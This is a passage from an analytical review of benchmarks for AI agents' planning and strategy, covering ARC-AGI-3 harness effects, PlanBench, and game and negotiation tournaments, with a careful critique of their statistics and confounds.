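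Transfer worked much better on the real robot. All of Gato's stacking data showed a red block going on a blue one. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of a person using the arm to put blue on green, and fine-tuned Gato on them along with some simulated examples. It succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task. Training on many tasks can evidently make a new skill easier to learn, although this one was close to a skill Gato already had.

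As evidence for the "High" rating, the scores support the claim that Gato acted in many domains, but not that it planned in each of them. Gato had copied experts in every domain where it scored well, and it needed new demonstrations and further training for the four tasks without that preparation. A rater who counts breadth separately would have little measured evidence for a high grade on planning.

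### SIMA 2 and games outside the training data

According to Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025), in *Making Universal Policies Universal*, Gato still had the most varied training of any such agent in early 2025. Their own system uses two networks. One generates the next three observations that an agent should see if it is carrying out its instructions, and the other infers the actions that would produce them. Pooling data from several agents with different abilities improved task completion in BabyAI by up to 42.20% compared with data from a single agent. This system makes an explicit but very short plan and Gato does not, but the BabyAI results for both measure only how well the agents did the tasks.

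Most newer generalist agents start from a large model that can already process language and images. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays 3D video games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. The team trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model, first on recorded play and then by reinforcement learning. Users instruct SIMA 2 in words, and it can write out its reasoning before acting.

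The SIMA 2 team scored the agent by the share of tasks it completed. Depending on the game, they checked success from the game's internal state, from text on the screen, or with five human raters per video. To exclude some accidental successes, certain tasks required the success message to stay on screen for several seconds, or the agent to stop acting once it was done. In the ten environments it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced players.

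The held-out games are more informative. SIMA 2 had no gameplay training in Minecraft or in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and it beat SIMA 1 by over 10% in each. The Minecraft tests used 50 types of task from the MineDojo benchmark. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 of these types, while SIMA 1 completed tasks of only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. The team also recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. On their first attempts, these players completed about 32% of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks.

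The team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person new to these games, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. The samples are small, and people learn so quickly that they stop being beginners after two or three tasks. People also failed more often because they ran out of time, while SIMA 2 failed more often because it explored badly. Minecraft is a doubtful example of an unfamiliar game, since Gemini had learned a great deal about it from text and images before SIMA 2 played it.

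Gemini models without SIMA's training did very badly on the same kind of task. In the training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. Both can presumably explain how to chop down a tree, but their low scores mostly reflect the difficulty of turning such knowledge into mouse movements, so they are weak evidence about planning. In another experiment, the team had Gemini Pro watch the recent play and give SIMA 2 its next instruction every few steps. Gemini Pro therefore did part of the planning, and a score for the combination would not show how well SIMA 2 plans alone.

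### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reduces the problem of prior knowledge by using simple games made for the purpose. It describes 135 environments, 110 of them private. Each presents a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, which the agent changes by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell. The agent is not told the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, build a model of how the environment works, decide what to aim for, and plan how to achieve it.

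The score rewards agents that need few actions. For each level *l*, the foundation compares the number of actions the agent took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*, and squares the ratio:

*S*ₗ = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)².

An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels carry more weight, so in an environment with five levels the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Suppose the human baseline is ten actions on every level, and an agent finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, which gives

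(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 11%.

The agent has finished more than half the levels but scores only 11%. A low percentage on ARC-AGI-3 can therefore mean that an agent learned the game slowly rather than not at all. Reasoning between moves does not lower the score, so an agent can score higher by thinking ahead instead of trying things out.

The foundation also used human testers to set the difficulty. Ten members of the public tried each environment, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public environments.

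When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, all the leading models scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.25% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the April version of the foundation's paper gives 0.50%. Between the two publications, the foundation replaced its baseline, the second-best human player, with a less demanding one and began giving some credit for beating it. Differences this small do not support a ranking.

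A total score does not show which of the four abilities an agent lacks. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance, and reports a hidden-set score of 16.53 in the benchmark's offline competition. *ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite view of perception, citing a variant of one environment where Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built by hand. The model could evidently read that environment well enough with the right strategy. In a second environment, however, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness, so the comparison does not show whether perception was the obstacle there.

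Scores then rose quickly from the previous record of 7.8% to 30.2%, which Claude Opus 5 reached in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though nobody has shown that it did. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The foundation deliberately made its private games different from its public ones, which limits how much training on similar puzzles could raise scores but doesn't eliminate the problem.

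### The model or the harness

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set the earlier record. When OpenAI investigated its low score, it found that the benchmark's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving Sol with only its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of this history as it grew. OpenAI changed one setting to keep the reasoning and another to summarise a long history instead of cutting it off, a method called compaction. With both changes, Sol's score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

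This 38.3% and the 30.2% for Opus 5 come from different tests, although some reports compared them. The official leaderboard excludes results from the public environments, which are easier. Sol's official score of 7.8% was already well below its 13.3% on the public set.

The foundation had left out special harnesses to avoid measuring their designers' ingenuity. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, responded to OpenAI by rejecting harnesses built for the benchmark but accepting general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost. This distinction seems reasonable because the Duke harness supplied a strategy for particular games, whereas keeping a model's own reasoning adds no information about any game.

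In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores on one of the private sets at different reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
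|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made a larger difference than the reasoning setting. Astra scored higher on the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none" than on the Standard harness with maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights this result and notes that news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the figures came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

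TNW's headline nevertheless overstates the harness's role. Sol used the same two kinds of setting, retained reasoning and compaction, and scored only 38.3% on easier environments, so the harness cannot explain the 99.9% score by itself. The model and the harness both contributed. Because the two settings changed together, the published scores do not show how much each one mattered.

Which score to use depends on what is being rated. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all work under the same conditions. It also tests whether a model can write down its plan well enough to continue from its own notes. The Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use the model, so its score is more relevant to what an agent can do in practice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's point about tools and memory implies that Astra's agency profile would need to specify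 the harness.

Besides the scores, ARC Prize published examples of Astra's notes, which are further evidence of planning. The notes record objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation that the model devised. One entry lists, in order, three changes the model intended to make to two of a game's mechanisms. Readers can compare such a plan with the actions that follow, which was not possible with Gato. In a third harness that allowed Astra to run code, it wrote its own search algorithms and planners, and for a maze with moving guards it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrols. The system then clearly included search, though the model had written the search code during the game.

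ARC Prize also reports that Astra, with maximum effort on the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median player among those who finished the level. Action counts measure how much experience of a game Astra needs, but not how much computing it uses. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 environments, while the human testers earned roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

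### Plans that a program can check

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to discover the rules before it can plan. In other tests, a language model is given the full rules and the goal and must produce a complete plan, which a program then checks. The best-known example is *PlanBench*, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022. Many of its problems involve rearranging stacks of blocks, one block at a time.

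The checker represents a situation as a set of facts, *s*. Each action *a* has preconditions that must hold, and it adds some facts and deletes others. If the preconditions hold, the action leads to

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A plan is correct if each action is possible when its turn comes and the goal is met at the end. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them, and the goal is to have A on B. The plan "lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up A, put A on B" passes. A plan that begins with picking up A fails because C is on top of it. The checker accepts any plan that works, so it doesn't need a reference answer.

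Stories and puzzles about blocks are common on the internet, so a model might get these problems right by following familiar patterns. The researchers controlled for this by disguising the vocabulary. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and one block being on another becomes "craves". The logical structure stays the same, so the two versions are equally easy for a conventional planning program. If a language model does worse on the disguised version, its success on the original depended partly on the words.

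In 2023, GPT-4 solved roughly a third of the ordinary block problems and fewer than 5% of the disguised ones. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It solved about 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. It still relied somewhat on familiar words, but they cannot explain its success on half of the disguised problems. These results are too old to describe the models of 2026.

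PlanBench isolates planning better than Gato's scores or ARC-AGI-3, but tests a narrower property. A correct plan shows that a system has the capability to plan that Carlsmith describes, but doesn't show that planning drives its behaviour. Its problems also lack the surprises that make an agent revise a plan halfway through.

Developers often cite METR's time horizon as evidence of how agentic their models have become. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks and measures or estimates how long each takes skilled people. It then fits a curve relating the agents' success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon is therefore predicted to have an even chance on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself works. The horizon measures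 the length of tasks, not how much planning they require. A two-hour programming task may consist of many small repairs, each prompted by the last error message, while a Sokoban puzzle that takes a person five minutes may require working out twenty moves before making the first.

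## Results in strategy and negotiation games

In strategy and negotiation games, unlike the block puzzles of PlanBench and the games of ARC-AGI-3, other players adapt to what the agent does. The agent has to anticipate their responses, and a memorised sequence of moves soon stops working. Strategy and negotiation games also produce winners, which makes it easy to rank models and tempting to treat the ranking as a measure of strategic ability.

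*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) summarises four benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 that current ones build on. GTBench and GameBench collected classic board, card and auction games. Language models were competitive in games with chance or hidden information but struggled in games with neither. NegotiationArena covered several kinds of bargaining, and strategies varied little among models. In LLM-Deliberation, several parties with secret preferences negotiated over several issues at once.

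### Win rates, payoffs and Elo

The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of games a player wins. The number of players determines what counts as a good rate, since equally strong players each win half of their two-player games but only a quarter of their four-player games. The payoff, the points or money a player ends up with, also shows how narrowly the losers lost. Neither measure accounts for the opponents' strength.

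Elo ratings do. If players A and B have ratings *R_A* and *R_B*, the formula predicts that A will score

*E_A* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the game, A's rating changes to

*R_A*′ = *R_A* + *K*(*S_A* − *E_A*).

*S_A* is A's actual score, and *K* is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. Suppose A has 1600 points, B has 1500 and *K* is 32. The formula predicts a score of 0.64 for A. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36 ≈ 11.5 points and B loses the same number. If A loses, it drops 20.5 points, because a loss is further from the predicted score. Over many games, the ratings settle where players score about as well as the formula predicts.

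Only differences between ratings within the same pool of players are meaningful. Stockfish's lead of 208 points over Leela Chess Zero, for example, corresponds to an expected score of about 77%. For games with more than two players, some benchmarks use TrueSkill, a related system that also estimates how uncertain each rating is.

### What a rating can hide

A rating depends heavily on the pool of opponents. Weak opponents don't punish bad plans, so a player can do well against them without looking ahead. *AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a small simulation with synthetic plans in which one side's win rate fell from 90% to 82% when its opponent could pick the best of eight replies instead of having just one.

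Elo also assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale. Suppose A beats B in 75% of games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%. If they all play each other equally often, everyone scores 50% and gets the same rating, so the formula wrongly predicts that every pairing is even. If instead A and C each play B three times as often as they play each other, A scores 62.5% and C scores 37.5%. A then looks much stronger than C, even though C wins 75% of their games. This could happen when a developer enters many versions of the same model.

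Starting positions may also be unequal. Organisers can compensate by rotating seats or replaying each game with the sides swapped, but random assignment evens out any advantage only over many games.

If a model forfeits the game for naming an illegal move, its rating partly measures how well it follows the rules, but if the software supplies a legal move instead, some of the play is not the model's own. Errors in the software that reads the answers can also distort a result. Albayaydh and Zhao first measured a much lower success rate for unstructured bargaining than the roughly 97% they obtained after correcting how their software detected agreements. Time limits can distort results too, because a slow model may lose a position it could have won with more time.

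Finally, many tournaments are too short to distinguish skill from luck. Two equal players have about a 12% chance of finishing a 20-game series at 14–6 or a more lopsided score, and 14–6 corresponds to a gap of almost 150 Elo points. Over 100 games, equal players would almost never finish at 70–30, the same ratio, by luck.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched the Game Arena platform in 2025. Its opening event was a chess knockout between eight language models, and Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* says each match had at most four games. If no games are drawn, a model with a 40% chance of winning each game would still win such a match 18% of the time and tie it another 35%. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says the permanent rankings will instead use more than a hundred matches between every pair of models.

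Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google added poker and the deception game Werewolf because real decisions, unlike those in chess, are rarely based on complete information. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every ranking at the time, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. The article says chess tests logical thinking, Werewolf tests social skills, and poker tests how models handle risk. These descriptions are reasonable, but a ranking cannot confirm them, since a model might win at Werewolf either because it detects lies or because the other models are easily persuaded.

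### Timed Risk

Ekne (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, had four models compete against one another at Risk, a board game of conquest. A model won by holding 65% of the territories. On each turn, a model had 90 seconds to write a plan and another 90 to carry it out. The software helped all four follow the rules, and the models rotated seats. Ekne wanted to measure how complete systems perform under time limits, which static benchmarks don't measure.

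Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of the 32 games, GPT-5.1 won 6, Claude Opus 4.7 won 4 and Kimi K2.6 won 2. If the players were equally strong, a result this uneven would occur about 15 times in a million. Gemini won ten games in each half of the series.

Ekne then separated planning from execution. Four models still wrote the plans, but Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper and faster model, carried out all of them.

| Planner | Wins when it also executed | Wins with Gemini 3 Flash executing |
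|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.5) | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 6 |

The second set of results is about what chance would produce if the models were equally good. Gemini's drop from 20 wins to 8 is too large to be due to chance, so much of its original lead must have come from something other than its written plans, such as speed or skill at turning a plan into attacks. The comparison is not exact, because Ekne used a newer OpenAI model in the second series.

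The four models may still differ in how well they plan. If one planner's true win rate were 40% and the others' were 20% each, a standard test on 32 games would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Carrying out a plan in Risk also involves planning, because the player has to choose each attack after seeing how the last one went. Ekne gave this job to another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rather than to conventional code, so Gemini 3 Flash did some of the planning. The experiment therefore compared the value of plans written before the turn.

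Ekne recommends such hybrids because they cost less. In a separate 15-game series, Gemini 3.1 Pro planning for Gemini 3 Flash won eight games, Pro alone won four and Flash alone won three. The hybrid cost an estimated $2.80, less than half of the $6.28 for Pro alone. The results don't clearly show that the hybrid plays better, though. If all three players were equally strong, one of them would still win at least eight of 15 games about a quarter of the time.

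The clock may also explain why GPT-5.1 beat newer OpenAI models in another 32-game series. Ekne notes that the format penalises planning that runs too long, so a model that would play better with unlimited time could rank lower here.

### Cattle Trade

*CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a German card game into a test for AI agents. Four players collect sets of four animal cards by buying cards at auction or challenging each other to secret trades. In a trade, the challenger lays money cards face down, some of them worth nothing, and the opponent must either accept them unseen or make a counter-offer. The final score is the total value of a player's sets multiplied by the number of sets, so three sets worth 1,250 in total score 3,750, while two sets worth 1,800 in total score 3,600. A game lasts 50 to 60 turns. Müller and Müller say it tests whether an agent can combine bidding,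 bargaining, bluffing and budgeting, which other benchmarks test separately.

Seven low-cost language models and three rule-based programs played a total of 242 games. TrackerAgent counts cards and estimates how much money its opponents have, SetRaceAgent pursues complete sets, and EconomyAgent limits its spending. The ratings and measures below come from 98 of the games.

| Player | TrueSkill rating | Points per coin spent | Share of bids made with no new rival bid |
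|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 1.77 | 21.7% |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 28.7 | 1.55 | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 1.46 | 6.8% |
| SetRaceAgent (program) | 27.3 | 1.46 | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.80 | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 0.70 | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 0.74 | 74.6% |
| EconomyAgent (program) | 22.1 | 0.78 | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 0.69 | 9.1% |
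| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 0.23 | 78.5% |

The margins of error are about three points either way, and nearly five for Sonnet, which played only 14 games. This makes the order of adjacent entries in the table uncertain. The order also depends on the measure used. TrackerAgent won 53.6% of its games and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 44.9%, but Flash Lite had the higher median score, 3,930 against 3,550. Card order adds a lot of noise, and Gemini 3 Flash's scores ranged from 0 to over 10,000.

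One model faced three programs in 168 of the 242 games, and some of these 168 also count towards the table. How often a model won depended on which programs it faced. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won a larger share of its games when two of the opponents were EconomyAgents. When two were TrackerAgents, only Gemini 3 Flash still won most of its games.

TrackerAgent has no long-term plan. It keeps track of what it has seen and makes the move that looks best at the moment. It still outranked six of the seven models, so a high rank in this game does not require much planning. The models' low ranks are weak evidence of how the strongest models would perform, because Müller and Müller tested cheap ones at low reasoning effort.

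### Bargaining that creates value

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the board game Sidereal Confluence, in which a good deal leaves both sides better off. Each player runs a different economy that lacks some of the resources it needs. Players make binding trades, convert resources into more valuable ones, and bid in sealed auctions for assets that bring benefits later. The benchmark is meant to test valuation, bargaining and long-term investment.

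The team used models ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one experiment, the same model controlled every player, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash produced the most value. Because trade creates wealth in this game, the experiment measures how well copies of a model prosper together, and a model could do well while being easy for others to exploit. Feng and colleagues therefore also ran mixed games and calculated Elo ratings, starting from 1500. But the tournament had only 20 games, with many models and unequal starting positions, so the ratings can suggest little more than that strong models remain competitive in mixed games.

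The transcripts are more informative. In one, an agent held a scarce resource that several others wanted, but it accepted the first reasonable offer without asking for more or waiting for a rival bid. In another, each turn looked sensible by itself, but the agent never bought productive assets early enough to benefit from them. Feng and colleagues call such failures passive bargaining and short-horizon planning. They also say that agents paid too much for ships, for example by trading three units of industry, listed at 3, for one ship, listed at 1. That is less clear, because players bid with ships in the auctions, and a ship may well be worth more than its listed value just before an auction.

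*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) distinguishes reaching a deal from the deal's value. It simulates six countries that negotiate tariffs and trade shares over five years. A program converts each signed deal into specific terms, rejects impossible ones, and calculates how much trade the exporters can deliver. The final score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and supply targets. In each game, two types of agent control three countries each, and they swap countries in a second game to offset unequal starts.

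| Agent | Proposals accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model with step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same with memory within a game | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC, the researchers' own agent | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to value. The table supports this only in part, because agreement rate and final score rank the five agents in the same order. The agreement rate does not, however, reflect the size of the gaps between agents. TACTIC is five points ahead of the agent with memory on agreements but more than eight ahead on the final score. The ranking also depends on the opponent. Against the fixed-rules agent, the agent with memory scored 65.4 and TACTIC 63.1, although with five games per matchup this reversal may be noise.

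### Judging the play itself

A final result combines hundreds of decisions, so researchers also examine play as it happens. The most direct method is to grade single moves where the best move is known. In Albayaydh and Zhao's sealed-bid auction, the best strategy is always to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. One model did this in all 30 trials and another in 3.3% of them, though the second model's bids were usually close to that value. With both models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so the difference could not be seen from the outcome alone.

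Most games have no such formula, so researchers rely on proxies. Müller and Müller count bids that exceed a player's money, a clear mistake. Their other measures are harder to interpret. Raising one's own unanswered bid looks foolish, but it is not a reliable sign of weak play. DeepSeek once went from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds with no competitor, but the successful TrackerAgent and SetRaceAgent also raised unanswered bids in more than half of their bids, while Claude Haiku rarely did and still finished near the bottom. Points per coin follows the ranking, but partly because the final score is in the numerator.

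To find out whether a player forecasts its opponents' responses, researchers can look for moves that make sense only if the player ignored those responses. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had the language model Qwen3-Next-80B play all three parties to a negotiation. One party requested a plan, another put a single plan to the vote, and any "no" left everyone with a fallback. In one game the fallback gave the parties 41, 42 and 42 points. The proposer offered a plan that gave itself 77, the second party 33 and the third 71. The second party voted no, as its own interest required. Another available plan would have given all three more than the fallback, with 57, 47 and 50 points.

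Two versions of the proposer played each of the 60 games, and one also saw how many parties would gain from each plan. The group reached a deal that benefited everyone in 6 games without this number and in 31 with it. Choosing among the four plans at random would have put such a deal to the vote about half the time. In an earlier check, the model had identified its own best payoff in 11 of 12 cases and cast all 12 deciding votes correctly. It could evidently read the payoffs, but it seldom took the other parties' votes into account when making an offer. As Ali also notes, the improvement does not prove that the model began to forecast those votes, because it could have just picked any option marked "3".

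When players write out their plans, evaluators can also check whether their actions match their stated aims. Ekne examined 946 turns of Risk and found that Gemini mentioned the winning condition in 58.5% of its plans, while no other model did so in more than 3.1%. Gemini also made at least six conquests on 38.7% of its turns, compared with 28.9% for Claude, the next best. Across all models, players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when the plan included an explicit goal, and 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini wrote most of the plans with explicit goals, and it mentioned the goal more often when it already held more territory, so the figures don't show that stating the goal improved play.

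### Tactics in Diplomacy messages

In Diplomacy, much of the game takes place in private messages, so a player's tactics are on record. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, coded messages for eight tactics:

- discussing moves;
- sharing information about other players;
- giving reasons;
- building rapport;
- apologising;
- expressing personal thoughts;
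- paying compliments;
- offering reassurance.

Labelling the messages from thousands of games by hand was impractical, so the researchers used a language model, Qwen3-8B. To check its labels, three of the researchers labelled 128 messages themselves. Their agreement was 0.678 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but is more reliable when some labels are rare. The model's labels agreed moderately well with theirs, and more closely than crowd workers' labels did. Apologies and compliments were easy to identify, but personal thoughts were difficult.

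In human games, players who used any of the eight tactics more often tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations ranged from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves, so even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Models that predicted short-term success from the tactics were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a trivial guess. Eventual winners used more tactics than losers even when they held the same number of centres. These results do not show that the tactics caused the success, because players who write more will use more of every tactic, and a player with good prospects may have more allies to write to.

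Li and colleagues then took 1,000 negotiations from human games and had three small models write the next reply. They averaged how often each tactic appeared per sentence and calculated the distance between the model's profile *m* and the human profile *h*:

distance = √( Σ*ᵢ* (*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*)² ), summed over the eight tactics.

The 24-billion-parameter Magistral came closest to the human profile, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it. All three models differed from people most persistently on personal thoughts and reassurance. Further training on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the player gained centres brought all three closer to the human profile.

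Part of this distance may only reflect message length. The researchers label whether a tactic appears in a message, then divide by the number of sentences, so reassurance scores 0.5 in a person's two-sentence message but 0.25 in a model's four-sentence message. More importantly, the models wrote single replies and never played a game, so the study cannot show whether sounding more human would help them win. Testing that would require full games. Kong and colleagues cite a 2026 harness by Duffy and colleagues that lets any language model play Diplomacy with messages.

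### When the same benchmark gives different answers

LLM-Deliberation has had two independent reproductions. In its games, six parties negotiate over five issues, such as the height of a building. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it will accept. A deal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the two with a veto. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) obtained results close to the original ones and found that larger models generally did better. It also found a bug in the code that counts acceptable deals.

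Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, asked whether the benchmark ranks models consistently. The table gives the percentage of successful deals in each game. The figures for GPT-4 come from the original study, and those for the other models come from 20 runs each. The last column shows the results for a simple program that uses no language model.

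| Game | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81 | 55 | 80 | 85 | 63 |
| Base, reworded | 86 | 55 | 60 | 95 | not tested |
| Game 1 | 65 | 35 | 25 | 80 | 79 |
| Game 2 | 70 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 68 |
| Game 3 | 86 | 55 | 0 | 80 | 83 |

With 20 runs, a difference of ten percentage points is only two deals and may well be luck, but Mistral-Small's fall from 80% to 0% is too large to be luck. The model would appear to negotiate about as well as Qwen if tested only on the base game, and to be unable to negotiate at all if tested only on Game 3.

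Prompt wording affects some models far more than others. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of including or omitting four parts of the prompt, one of which was the instruction to plan. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen's ranged only from 80% to 95%. Qwen did better in every combination, by 20 to 85 percentage points. When success instead required all six parties to accept, GPT-4o mini did at least as well as Qwen in every combination. Both models also did slightly better with all four parts removed than with all four present, which would be surprising if the planning instruction were essential.

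Some of the original measurements were wrong because of formatting and software errors. The benchmark recorded how often agents leaked their secret scores, but in the reproduction most leaks occurred because a model omitted a formatting tag and the software then published its private notes. The code also accepted an earlier deal when the last one was invalid, which inflated the success rate. These bugs mostly affect weaker models, since GPT-4 followed the format.

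The games were also less varied than they seemed. All five supplied games concern construction projects, as do all ten new ones that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues generated with the original prompt. When they reworded the prompt, other settings appeared, including military budget negotiations and conference planning. A model's score on the construction games is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in those settings.

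### Decisions made by ordinary code

The simple program in the table shows that these games may require little planning. Each of its agents takes the current proposal and goes through the issues in random order, changing them in its own favour until the deal meets the agent's minimum. The program cannot persuade, bluff or plan for later rounds. Yet it did better than GPT-4o mini in all four games in which Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested it, and it reached deals acceptable to all six parties more often than the original study reported for GPT-4. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a language model reached its deals by planning.

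When an agent combines a language model with code, its rating applies to the combination. TACTIC, the best agent in *TradeWar*, runs on GPT-4o mini, as do the weaker language-model agents it beat. The model proposes a plan, writes the messages and reflects on what went wrong. Ordinary code scores past experiences, keeps a profile of each opponent's reliability and blocks proposals that break the rules. Without memory, opponent profiles, planning and reflection, the agent scored 51.6. Adding them one after another raised the score to 55.3, 59.0, 63.9 and finally 68.8, with no change to the model's weights.

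The planning step accounts for 4.9 of those 17.2 points, although the figure might have been different if Kong and colleagues had added the parts in another order. GPT-4o mini still chooses between legal deals, but it plans using the code's judgements about which past deals were successes and which partners seem trustworthy. In Cattle Trade, Müller and Müller have the software work out which money cards to hand over after an auction, but the model must pick every card in a secret offer, so any bluff comes from the model.

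## Removing search from game-playing systems

Kong and colleagues measured what each part of their negotiating agent contributed by adding the parts one at a time. With a program that searches, researchers can instead keep the trained network, switch the search off, and see how much worse the program plays. The results vary widely. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, lost more than 2,000 Elo points without search, while its descendant MuZero kept about 90% of its score on a typical task.

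### How tree search chooses a move

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures by running many simulations, each of which normally adds one new position. The policy guides which moves the search examines, and the value function estimates how good the resulting positions are.

For each move *a*, the program keeps a count *N*(*a*) of the simulations that started with it and the average value *Q*(*a*) that they returned. *P*(*a*) is the probability the policy gives the move. If the program has run *N* simulations so far, the next one starts with the move that has the highest

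score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

Real programs also multiply the second term by a constant or a slowly growing factor. That term is large for moves that have a high probability under the policy but few simulations in the search. It shrinks as a move is simulated more, so the evaluations gradually outweigh the policy's initial probabilities.

Suppose a player has two legal moves, A and B. The policy gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. The value function estimates the player's chance of winning at 0.6 after A, but at 0.1 after the opponent's best reply to A. After B, the estimate is 0.5 at every search depth. A move that the search has not tried yet has a *Q* of 0.

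| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move explored | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (the policy prefers it) | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | A | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.57 | A | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.69 | B | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.90 | B | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | B | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.74 | B | 0.5 |
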